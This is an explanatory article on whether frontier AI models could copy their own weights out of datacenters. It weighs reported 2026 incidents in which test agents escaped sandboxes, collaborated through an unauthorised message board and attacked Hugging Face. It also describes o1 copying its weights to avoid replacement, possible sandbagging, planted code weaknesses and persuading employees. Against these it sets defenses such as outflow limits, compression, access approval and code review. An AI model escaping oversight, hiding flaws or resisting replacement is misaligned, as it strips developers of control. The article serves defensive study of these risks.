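# Can security measures stop a frontier AI from copying itself out of its datacenter?

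## What it would mean for a model to leave its datacenter

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models, known as frontier models, on guarded servers in datacenters. Researchers have worried about self-exfiltration for years, and the subject reached the news in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had left their test environment and attacked another company. Some people argue that a model able to do hacking work that takes human experts several days could get past any protection around its weights. Others reply that fairly ordinary measures can keep the weights in. Who is right depends on where the weights are stored, what a running model can access from there,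 and what counts as getting out.

### Weights and copies

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights then stay fixed. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and turns the result back into text, one fragment of a word at a time. The program that does the multiplying is short by comparison, and programs of that kind are public, so for practical purposes the file of weights is the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it, but anyone who has a copy of the file and a set of specialised processors with enough memory to hold it can do so.

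As long as the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse requests, read what the model writes, or switch it off. Once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer has to find that machine and then persuade or compel its owner, who may not answer. By then there may be more copies, since files are easy to duplicate. The nearest thing to evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on these open-weight models, concluded that nobody can recall them after release, and that users can bypass their safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model does what it would normally refuse). The comparison is inexact because many people download a popular open model within days, whereas an exfiltrated one might at first be a single file on one rented machine,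 and somebody who found it early enough could delete it.

### The three machines

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that some of its text acts as commands to open files, run programs or visit websites. An agent usually runs on at least three machines. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, describes them in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. The inference server holds the weights and produces the model's output. The scaffold server runs the agent's loop. It keeps the record of the task, sends that record to the inference server and acts on the output. The execution server runs the agent's commands. It is normally a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to confine their effects.

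Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The scaffold server combines the request with its standing instructions and sends both to the inference server, which returns text containing a command, such as one to run the program and print the error. The scaffold server extracts the command and passes it to the execution server, which runs it and returns the error message. The scaffold server adds the message to the record and sends the longer record to the inference server. This repeats until the model gets stuck or reports that the job is done. Before passing a command on, the scaffold server can also have a weaker but more trusted model check whether the command looks safe, and can drop it or refer it to a person.

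This loop gives the agent no control over the inference server. The server outputs text, and the commands in that text run on a different machine, which ordinarily has no copy of the weights. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and working on someone's laptop. The computation with the weights happens in Anthropic's datacenter, but the commands run on the laptop, which has no access to the datacenter. The agent could in theory try to hack into the datacenter, but it would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

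Redwood Research expects companies to use this layout even where "everyone involved is being pretty careless", and cites OpenAI's agent tests of its o1 model and the evaluations run by the independent group METR. This seems reasonable, because the motive is largely convenience. A shared inference server can process many users' requests together, which is cheaper than giving each agent its own model. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* gives similarly practical reasons for running the loop (which Anthropic calls the "harness") apart from the sandbox in a product for its customers. The model can start work before any sandbox exists, and passwords and keys stay away from the place where the model's code runs.

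In small set-ups, one computer may serve as both scaffold server and execution server. A more serious exception to their separation is research that needs weights on the execution server itself. Redwood Research thinks some of the agents' work will probably require this, and the separation then no longer protects the weights the agent has been working on.

### Four events under one word

In 2026, news reports used "escape", "breaking out" and "going rogue" for events that involve different machines in this layout. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) used "breaking out of the test lab" in its headline, but its main example was an attack on another company's servers. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described models that had got out of internal testing, though its title alone could easily suggest that the weights had left the companies' datacenters.

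*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), an essay mostly for general readers, distinguishes four types of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Sourbut treats this as a familiar problem, since anything on the internet is in principle open to technical attack or trickery, and he estimates that cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage a year. AI agents can now be the intruders. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gone beyond the intended bounds of a test and compromised the real systems of three organisations.

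Breaking out, or sandbox escape, means that a model's actions reach systems outside its sandbox, even if its weights stay where they are. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get what Scientific American described as hidden answers to the test. They got out through what Bloch (2026), in *AI models broke out of a testing environment*, called "an unknown vulnerability". This is usually called a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Defenders have no fix to install when an attacker first uses one, so they must rely on another layer of protection or on somebody noticing the attack.

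Full escape is completed self-exfiltration, in which the model's weights are copied to hardware outside the developer's control and run there. In the usual layout, a path from the sandbox to the internet doesn't give an agent access to the weights, because they are on another machine inside the company. The agent would still have to gain access to the weights and move them, as a very large file, out of the datacenter.

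In insider infiltration, the model gains some control over its own developer's systems, much as a dishonest employee might, and its weights can stay where they are. One result could be a rogue deployment, in which copies of the model run without human knowledge or permission. Sourbut wrote on 9 October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

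*But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 blog post about the Hugging Face incident, argued that OpenAI had failed to notice the sandbox escape for days, that a copy of the model could for all anyone knew be running on someone else's computer, and that companies should have to prove after every such escape that no weights left, however unlikely a leak seems. Several readers objected. One knew of no disclosure or suggestion of a breach involving OpenAI's weights, and expected movement through the company's own network to produce many more signals than a sandbox escape. Another assumed that the inference servers were separate from the test servers and much better secured, but admitted that this was a guess.

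Given the layout, the objectors are probably right about the incident. But OpenAI's silence about a breach is weak evidence that none occurred, because the company was slow to find the sandbox escape. Only a check of its internal records could settle whether one occurred.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades these events differently. It uses five warning levels for loss of control, starting from Level 0 for normal operation, and puts the 2026 incidents at Level 2 because of behaviours such as deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. This scale measures how worrying the conduct is, while Sourbut's types concern where its effects reach. An agent could deceive its testers thoroughly without its weights moving, so a high grade on the institute's scale would not by itself mean that a full escape was close.

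### Theft, ability and inclination

People can also steal a model's weights. Theft by a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would put a working copy outside the developer's control, just as a successful self-exfiltration would, and many of the same protections guard against both. Companies had a strong commercial reason to install these protections anyway, since a competitor could use stolen weights.

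An outside thief has to get into the company's network first, whereas a model at work inside the company starts with whatever access its job requires. Once the weights are out, the thief has the advantage, because a well-funded thief probably has hardware waiting, while a model that had copied itself out would need to find some and keep paying for it. If a person tells a model to copy its own weights, the case is mixed, but it still counts as self-exfiltration under the definition above.

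A model's ability to leave its datacenter is separate from its inclination to leave, and the public evidence on each comes from different sources. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quoted a test of inclination in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 model came across memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due to be replaced by a new model. In 2% of cases, it tried to copy what it took to be its weights over the new model. The scenario was artificial, the model is now old, and the result has no bearing on whether o1 could have copied its real weights off a real server.

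The Hugging Face incident is closer to the reverse, because the agent showed ability but no sign of wanting to leave. The security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed careless engineers and said, "Capability is not the same thing as intent." An expert in Scientific American agreed that the agent had "not gone rogue". Fortune (2026) quoted a similar warning about the Anthropic cases, that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

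That seems right about motive, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had asked its models to solve a test, and the models came up with the break-in themselves as a way to do it. A model could likewise come up with copying its weights if a copy would help with some task. A person could also order a model to copy itself. Even if a model misbehaves in only 2% of runs, ten thousand runs would include two hundred attempts. It therefore makes sense to judge security by assuming that a model does try to copy itself and asking whether it would succeed.

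That depends on skill, which is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a human expert would take, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a two-day time horizon in cyber work completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert two days.

### Three senses of "stopped"

An escape is prevented if no weights reach an outside computer, either because the model cannot access them or because the file cannot get out. It is caught midway if the attempt makes some progress but a person or an automatic monitor cuts it off before a complete copy exists elsewhere. There may be time to do this because the file is large and a fragment of it is of little use. An escape is undone if a complete copy gets out but somebody then finds and shuts down that copy and any further copies. The same event can be stopped in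 one of these senses but not in another. Bloch recounts that Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion, so that break-in was caught midway. OpenAI had already failed to prevent the sandbox escape that led to it.

For a single attempt at full escape, the chance that a loose copy survives is

P(survives) = P(not prevented) × P(not caught, if not prevented) × P(not undone, if neither prevented nor caught).

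If each of these chances is one in ten, one attempt in a thousand leaves a lasting copy. But the second and third chances apply only to a model that has already beaten the earlier defenses, and a model skilled enough to defeat prevention is probably also better than most at avoiding notice and hiding its copies. If that raises the second and third chances to nine in ten, about eight attempts in a hundred leave a lasting copy, even though prevention is as strong as before. The claim that a sufficiently able model would get past *any* protection has to be true at all three points, so a defender needs to stop the model at only one of them, though that defense has to work against the same model that has beaten the others.

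## The case that a model able to do multi-day cyber work would get out

The argument that a skilled enough model would get its weights out starts from what human hackers have already done. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Teams of skilled people, given enough time, have broken into well-defended networks.
2. A model that completes cyber tasks taking human experts several days has skill comparable to theirs.
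3. The model also works faster than people, can run as many copies at once, and starts from a position inside the company.
4. Defenders have to close every way out, while the model needs only one.
5. Nobody can reverse an escape that has succeeded.
6. Therefore such a model, if it tries, will sooner or later get its weights out past any protection, and the loss will be permanent.

The qualification "if it tries" is needed because nothing in the premises gives the model a reason to leave. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, addressed this gap in the essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Researchers were building tests for many dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or persuading people. For the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions, Leike thought the most important question was whether the model could steal its own weights. If it can,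 safety depends on the model not wanting to leave, and Leike put the burden of proving that on the developer.

Leike's claim is weaker than the conclusion above. He called security "a natural line of defense that is very important to hold" and never wrote that it was hopeless. He did point out that under tighter security only more capable models can escape, and those can do more harm once they are out. Even so, security that delays the first escape gives the developer more time to find out what goals its models have.

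The routes out that Leike listed include persuading an employee to copy the weights, deceiving an employee into doing it, and exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. Only the last needs much cyber skill. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes people as often the weakest link in security and says current models can persuade as well as humans in some contexts. A model might therefore get out well before it could complete a multi-day cyber task. This supports the conclusion that a model capable of such tasks would get out, but it also makes cyber ability a poor warning sign, because a company could monitor its models' hacking scores and still lose the weights through an employee. That risk depends on how many employees can copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

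### A forecast from April 2025

Few people have put numbers on any of this. The main exception is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. *AI 2027* was presented as a forecast, with 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, though the forecasters' median estimates were somewhat later. *Security Forecast* estimates how well the leading American company, given the made-up name OpenBrain, would protect its weights, and how likely the company's best model would be to defeat that protection.

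Dean distinguishes three outcomes. In partial subversion, the model controls enough computers to run work that nobody monitors, and people either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the machines down entirely. In full subversion, it controls a whole cluster, including the controls for switching it on and off, so people would have to intervene physically to stop it. In self-exfiltration, the model copies itself to any storage outside the place where its overseers intended it to stay. This definition is slightly broader than the usual one, since it includes an unused copy on a hard drive in another of the company's buildings.

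These are his estimates of the chance of success for OpenBrain's best model:

| Date in the scenario | Partial subversion | Full subversion | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Dean expects hacking ability to grow much faster than security, so the chance of escape rises, but it stays low for longer than the argument would suggest. By April 2027 in the scenario, the model completes half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals 24 hours, or three working days. Dean gives this model, which can already do multi-day cyber work, a 1% chance of getting its weights out. The chance is still only 4% in August, when the tasks would take the same team ten working weeks. It reaches 30% with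 a model that can do about a century of the team's work, at a company that by then has the strongest grade of security. If these estimates are right, a model with a time horizon of a few days is unlikely to escape, but models should be expected to become able to escape not long afterwards.

The numbers are one person's judgement. Dean started from a poll of about ten security professionals. Their pooled answer was that a model would need to handle roughly 300-day tasks to get out of a datacenter secured against ordinary state hackers. He then lowered the resulting chances substantially to allow for larger files and better security. For example, ability alone implied a 50% chance of self-exfiltration for the leading Chinese company's model in December 2027, and Dean cut it to 10%.

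### How 2026 compares

Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. It rated models as very strong at helping people to hack but left open how well they hacked alone.

That changed within two months. Anthropic reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days on its own. The scenario had predicted this for early 2027, so it came about a year early, according to the *AI 2027 tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. Progress on most of the other capability predictions was still behind schedule. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario farfetched a year earlier, now thought many of its details were "scarily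 close to our reality".

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, considered METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Dean, who co-wrote the update, had extended the hacking figures in his forecast by assuming that they grow along with research speed. Moving his table forward by five months would put December 2026 at about May 2027 in the scenario. The chance of self-exfiltration would then be between 1% and 4%, and the chance of partial subversion between 5% and 30%. This is a rough reading, because hacking ability may not follow research speed closely. Dean also assumed that security improves on schedule, and a company that had fallen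 behind would be easier to escape from.

No full escape had come to light by October 2026, when Sourbut still classed one as hypothetical. This fits Dean's forecast of a less than 1% chance, but it is weak evidence for it, because someone who put the chance at 10% would also have expected no escape that year.

### Break-ins by people

The historical premise is mostly sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research indicates that AI datacenters may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and intruders have already broken into Microsoft's email systems. Sourbut adds that attackers sometimes breach even computers kept off any network. Many security specialists also expect model weights to be stolen. Dean reports that at a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's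 weights from an American company before 2030.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. This is weak evidence of good protection, since a successful thief has no reason to announce it and a company that discovered the theft might well keep quiet. Still, the known break-ins mostly targeted data such as emails, which are far smaller than a frontier model's weights and which many people need to read every day.

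The larger difficulty is that the break-ins were the work of large state teams. In the grades of attacker that Dean takes from RAND, an American research organisation, an ordinary operation by a capable state involves about a hundred people and lasts about a year. The success of such teams is good evidence about a model that could do a hundred person-years of work, but much weaker evidence about one that completes half of the tasks that take one expert several days.

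### Speed, copies and position

A model might make up some of that difference through speed and numbers. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) argues that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of four respects (speed, scale, scope or sophistication) to be useful to an attacker. At a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, seven teams' systems together found 54 new flaws in a target in four hours of computing, a pace that human specialists would find hard to match.

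Many copies of a model can work together on an attack, as they did against Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating the hack over several days through an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, and they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. A security plan that assumes an agent will work alone is therefore out of date.

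Extra copies help most when the work divides easily, as a search for flaws does. They help less when each step has to wait for the one before. They also make the activity easier to detect, because each copy runs on the developer's hardware and sends its commands through the developer's servers. Seven hundred agents therefore give monitors many more chances to notice something odd than a single agent would.

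An inside position helps most when an agent does the company's own research, because the agent might start with internal documents and working accounts. Dean also expects a model working in a datacenter to be well placed to spot mistakes in the datacenter's security. If people ask it to write security code, it could hide weaknesses there for later use. For this reason, he still gave the Chinese company's model a 10% chance of escape against the strongest grade of protection. The chance to write security code seems to be a model's most serious advantage over a human team, because outside attackers rarely help build the defenses they are trying to beat. But a company can limit this advantage, for example by having people or a different model check the code.

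### One way out, and no way back

A defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If a datacenter has ten ways out, and each is independently 90% likely to be secure, the chance that all ten are secure is only about 35%.

Whether the attacker has the advantage of needing only one opening depends on how the datacenter is built. Most ways out are too narrow to carry a file of several terabytes. A well-designed route also has several protections in a row, and the defender needs only one of them to hold.

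Defenders also gain from AI. Schneier, Adkins and Evron believe that attackers have long had the advantage and could now gain more, but they also describe how companies might use the same tools to find and fix flaws before release. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face used a different, open-weight AI to work out what was happening to the company. Dean tentatively expects that from 2028 both attack and defence will approach a limit that favours defence. If so, the period in which a model could get past any protection might be temporary.

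The premise that escapes are permanent has more support. Leike judged exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse" because somebody would have to find every copy. He also expected a model to find running and copying itself easier than getting out, since far more people can do the former. Recent tests fit this expectation. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole replication process in simplified trials from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. The missing steps limit what the trials show, but an escaped model could look for poorly secured computers.

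A permanent escape need not be a catastrophe. Leike thought an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones, because training a competitive successor takes large amounts of hardware and world-class skill. He imagined it finding a way to pay its own computing bills, possibly through crime, and causing "a lot of chaos and harm" without taking over the world.

### From half of the test tasks to one real escape

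The weakest step in the argument is from test results to comparable skill, though its defenders can cite some strong statements about current models. Anthropic said in April 2026 that frontier models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (quoted by the research institute BISI in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). After the Hugging Face attack, Astral Codex Ten went further and put AI hacking at or above the top human level. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to treat such skill as a risk of losing control of the model, as well as a tool for criminals.

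But an escape takes more than finding and exploiting flaws. The model would have to succeed at many steps in a row, against one particular target, while people who might notice were trying to stop it.

A model's time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is low for a task with many stages. Suppose an escape has ten stages, each about as hard as a task at the model's time horizon. The model would get through all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it completed each stage 80% of the time, it would escape in about 11% of attempts, and at 95% it would escape in about 60%. Retries would improve these odds a great deal, but a model detected at its first failed attempt would be unable to retry. A model that could repeat each stage indefinitely without being noticed would probably succeed eventually.

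The length of task that a model can do *reliably* is therefore more relevant, and it is much shorter. *Reevaluating AI 2027* gives METR's estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, this was 186 minutes in April 2026. METR's figures are for software work in general, so they are only a guide to hacking. This objection could also weaken quickly. A year earlier, the figure for OpenAI's o3 was 30 minutes. If it kept growing sixfold each year, it would reach three working days in mid-2027, although much of the growth came from a single jump to Mythos and may not continue at that rate.

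Test tasks are also easier than real ones in ways that their length doesn't capture. Somebody has usually checked that a test task has a solution, and the instructions state what counts as success. A real hacker may spend a week on an approach that was never going to work. Dean accounted for this by assuming that a typical real hacking task takes five times as long as its equivalent in a hacking competition, because a team would have to try about five approaches before one worked. The right factor for a frontier company's most guarded servers could be much larger. Criminals can move on to an easier victim when a network proves too hard, but a model trying to copy its own weights has to get them from wherever they are stored.

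The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that models can make this jump. The agents were looking for something a particular company held, and they got into its real systems. But Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts thought OpenAI might have set up its test environment badly, which would have made it easier to escape than it should have been. The attack was also detected. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an autonomous attack, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. An agent copying several terabytes out of a datacenter would have to go undetected until it had finished, or at least until it was too late to stop the copying.

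Leike wanted developers to run more realistic tests of whether a model can persuade the company's own engineers and whether it can find flaws in the software that protects the company's servers. A model could fail such tests after serious effort and still have a time horizon of several days, while one that passed would be dangerous even if its time horizon were short.

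## The case that the weights can be kept in

People who think the weights can be kept in accept that models may become excellent hackers and will sometimes escape their sandboxes. They argue that the developer decides where the weights are stored, who and what can read them, and how fast data can leave the datacenter, and can set these controls before a model tries to escape. An agent that escaped its sandbox would therefore have passed only the first barrier.

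### After a sandbox escape

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect models to eventually find a way out of an ordinary sandbox, because it depends on a large amount of software working correctly and software on that scale always has flaws. They propose cutting the model off from other networks except through one narrow interface, which leaves much less code to attack. Engineers might then be able to prove mathematically that the remaining code follows its specification.

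The inference server only answers requests, so it has no reason to open connections to other computers, and the company can forbid it to. Redwood Research thinks it should be "pretty simple" to secure the connections between the execution server and the inference server. Rules like these are easy to check. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described automatic tests that confirm two machines can't exchange traffic if they're meant to be isolated from each other.

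Redwood Research adds that an agent would need somewhere to send the weights, and that most people have no outside server ready to receive a file that large. This seems a minor obstacle for a model that can break into other companies' servers.

The company controls the inside position that the last section treated as an advantage for the model. Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, giving it its own network identity and permissions and keeping a detailed log of its actions. A company can restrict an agent much more tightly than an employee because the agent's tasks are narrower. For example, it might let a coding agent read the internet but send data only to a short list of sites, a rule no human software engineer could work under. Shah and colleagues call their thinking here particularly tentative, since few people have yet applied computer security to misbehaving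 models.

### Who needs to read the weights

Many teams work on a frontier model, and many people end up with access to its weights. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting access to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access. This helps with Leike's worry about persuasion, because the model would have to persuade two people. If it could persuade one employee in ten, and the two decided independently, it would persuade both in one pair out of a hundred. The true figure would probably be higher, since the second employee may simply trust the first.

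Research has been an exception, because some of it seems to need the weights on the machine where an agent's code runs. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes a way around much of this problem. Tinker, a product of the AI company Thinking Machines, lets researchers fine-tune and run a model through an interface while the weights stay on servers that the researchers don't control. They could still try to hack those servers, but Redwood Research thinks defending the servers is "wildly easier" than policing people who already hold the weights. The same reasoning applies to AI agents doing the research. Work that requires looking at individual weights may not be possible through such an interface, so some research would probably still need direct access.

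Encryption can protect the weights even from an intruder who has reached the server that holds them. Some processors keep data encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the chip, so anyone who copied the server's memory would get only scrambled numbers. Shah and colleagues think companies could introduce this more easily for running models than for training them. Using it in training would require larger changes to the infrastructure and make faults harder for engineers to find.

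### Outflow limits

Suppose all of this fails and the model controls the inference server. It still has to move the file. An outflow limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, so the shortest possible time for a full copy is

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

If outbound traffic were limited to one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about 231 days. The same limit would do little to protect most of what hackers steal. At one megabyte per second, a five-gigabyte mailbox would be gone in under an hour and a half.

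Ryan Greenblatt made the detailed case for such limits in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He imagined a datacenter with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. Several independent meters would measure the data on each outgoing cable. Some could have no internet connection, just a display for staff to read. The cables themselves could be too slow to carry the weights out in any reasonable time.

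A model can't make a slow cable faster by finding software flaws, so a physical limit on the cable's speed is the best answer to the claim that a skilled enough model would get past any protection. The model would need a person to change the equipment or carry a copy out of the building.

A limit mainly delays the copying, which helps only if someone is watching for it. If the company's monitors had a 1% chance each day of noticing the copying, it would go unnoticed for 23 days about 79% of the time, and for 231 days about 10% of the time. These figures favor the defender because they treat each day as an independent chance of detection, while a monitor with a blind spot may miss the same traffic every day.

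Anthropic already limits outflow from the systems that hold its weights. It announced "preliminary" limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hoped to lower them over time until it would very probably detect a theft before the thief had finished, even if the thief had compromised much of its network. To set the limits, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting intrusions generally.

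### Customers need the connection too

A company that sells access to its model can't set the limit on outgoing data below its customers' traffic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about one terabyte. A limit loose enough for that traffic would let the whole model out in a day. One reader's estimates, 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and each datacenter's daily text, give a similar result. A terabyte a day is about 12 megabytes per second, so the limit of one megabyte per second in the example above would be far too tight for a busy public service.

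The one-day figure is a worst case, in which the model uses the entire allowance and leaves no room for replies. Another reader suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. To stay hidden, the model could use only the capacity that customers weren't using. If that were 5% of a terabyte a day, copying two terabytes would take 40 days.

The company can also compress the replies before they leave. It runs copies of a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, on both sides of the boundary. Where the weaker model predicts the stronger model's next word well, almost no data has to cross, because the copy outside can fill in the word. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the text to 18% of its original size, or 9% when the weaker model had extra training on the topic. The company could then set a limit five to ten times tighter,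 so that copying out a one-terabyte model would take at least five to ten days instead of one. Asking the stronger model to rewrite its answers more concisely roughly doubled the compression on mathematics and coding problems.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme scheme. The weaker model drafts an answer and then asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits of data have to leave the datacenter. If this worked every time, copying the weights out would take about 250 days instead of one. But it closed only 7% to 72% of the gap between the two models, depending on the test, and the researchers don't consider it ready for use.

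Greenblatt hoped, more ambitiously, that a company's best model might send out less data over its whole life than its weights contain. A cap on its total output would then make a full copy over the network impossible, however slowly the model sent the data. If Rinberg and colleagues are right about OpenAI's traffic, a popular model's output would exceed the size of its weights within weeks, even with the compression they achieved on ordinary conversations.

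Compression can also help whoever is trying to get the weights out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed far more than normal use allows, so their size slows exfiltration less than it seems to.

Outflow limits look most promising for models that only the company's own staff use, since these have no customers to serve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, apparently more powerful than Mythos. Greenblatt suggests giving researchers machines next to the datacenter, with a separate limit on what leaves those machines. Most of the model's output, including its intermediate reasoning, could then stay on site. A company that tests its most capable models internally before releasing them could have its tightest limits in place when it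 knows least about how they behave. But agents doing research inside the company tend to have wider access than a customer's chatbot, and tight traffic limits would not make up for that.

Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that outflow limits could, fairly cheaply, make physical entry to the datacenter the only way to take the weights. He estimated a roughly 60% chance that serious effort on limits and compression would at least provide a useful line of defense. He is not a security expert and said he might have missed important considerations. Even so, his 25% estimate is a reason not to treat the 23-day calculation as a guarantee.

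### Paths that nobody planned

Separate machines in the same company usually share some services, such as those that handle logins or store code. A shared service connects to machines on both sides of a boundary, so a flaw in it can open an unintended path between them. This makes complete separation harder to achieve. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had retired some shared internal services, now required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. With that default, a forgotten connection is more likely to stop working than to stay open unnoticed.

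The company's code is a more difficult case. Agents at an AI company write software that later runs on other machines, possibly including the inference server, so their code can reach places the agents can't. Redwood Research thinks that once AI does most of the work in a company, changing shared code and infrastructure will probably be a model's best way to get out without help from employees.

The defense is again code review. At Anthropic, people review code before it joins the shared codebases, and a Claude model checks it for security flaws and for differences between what a change is meant to do and what it does. A model trying to plant a weakness would have to submit it to these checks, which is harder than working unseen. But as agents write more of the code, people have less time to review each change, and the company relies more on the reviewing model. Anthropic also acknowledges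 that its researchers' code enters the main codebase less consistently, so these checks miss some of it.

### The same models on the defending side

Attackers and defenders can both use capable models, but the developer can use its newest model first. The developer can give that model the full code and settings of the company's systems, have it attempt thousands of break-ins, and fix the weaknesses it finds. An escaping model can't test those systems as freely, because each failed attempt risks detection.

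Joshua Saxe makes a broader version of this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast. He founded the team at Meta that tests the hacking abilities of frontier models, and later left to co-found Abundant Security. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, and says it has already let them fix tens of thousands of software flaws. He also expects AI to improve monitoring greatly, because even the biggest technology companies have only dozens of people watching their networks, and AI could follow up far more suspicious events than they can.

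A frontier developer is unusually well placed to benefit from security measures. It knows exactly which servers hold the weights, owns or rents the hardware, and can record every connection to those servers. A hospital or small firm has perhaps two people to defend many kinds of data, on machines it may not have listed properly.

Shah and colleagues accept that an attacker needs only one flaw, but they expect the effort to be worthwhile because earlier security work has made flaws much harder for human hackers to find. Imperfect software can still contain a model if finding a usable series of flaws takes longer than the model can work unnoticed.

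The weak point is that the developer may be relying on the model it distrusts to test its defenses. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and on that basis thought the model "somewhat likely to fail" to break out of them. This assumed that the model was not consistently sandbagging, meaning deliberately holding back on what it could find. A model that meant to escape would have a reason to report most of the flaws it found and hide one. The developer can reduce this risk by having other models do the same search, or by planting flaws to see whether the model reports them. Neither method is conclusive, since an older model may be too weak to find the hidden flaw and a clever model may recognise the planted ones.

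### Would ordinary competence have been enough?

Saxe believes that basic security practices would have stopped the 2026 incidents. He says the sandboxes were too weak and nobody seemed to be monitoring the models, though human monitoring was standard practice. He blames companies that race to release new models, with staff who work sixty-hour weeks and treat the security of training runs much as a graduate computer science lab might. He worked at Meta and says he can't speak directly to what happened inside the other companies.

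Anthropic partly agrees in its account of its own incidents. It described them as "a failure of operational security" and said it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the settings of the test environment, when it needed several. It also blamed its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation would have contained that behavior without correcting it, and the case that the weights can be kept in requires only containment.

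The OpenAI incident is harder to blame on carelessness alone, because the models used a zero-day vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox, and correct settings might not have stopped them. The incident lasted for days, though, so monitoring could have ended it sooner. As far as anyone has disclosed, the incidents tested only sandboxes, not the barriers around the weights. They are good evidence that companies neglect precautions, but weaker evidence of how well those precautions could work.

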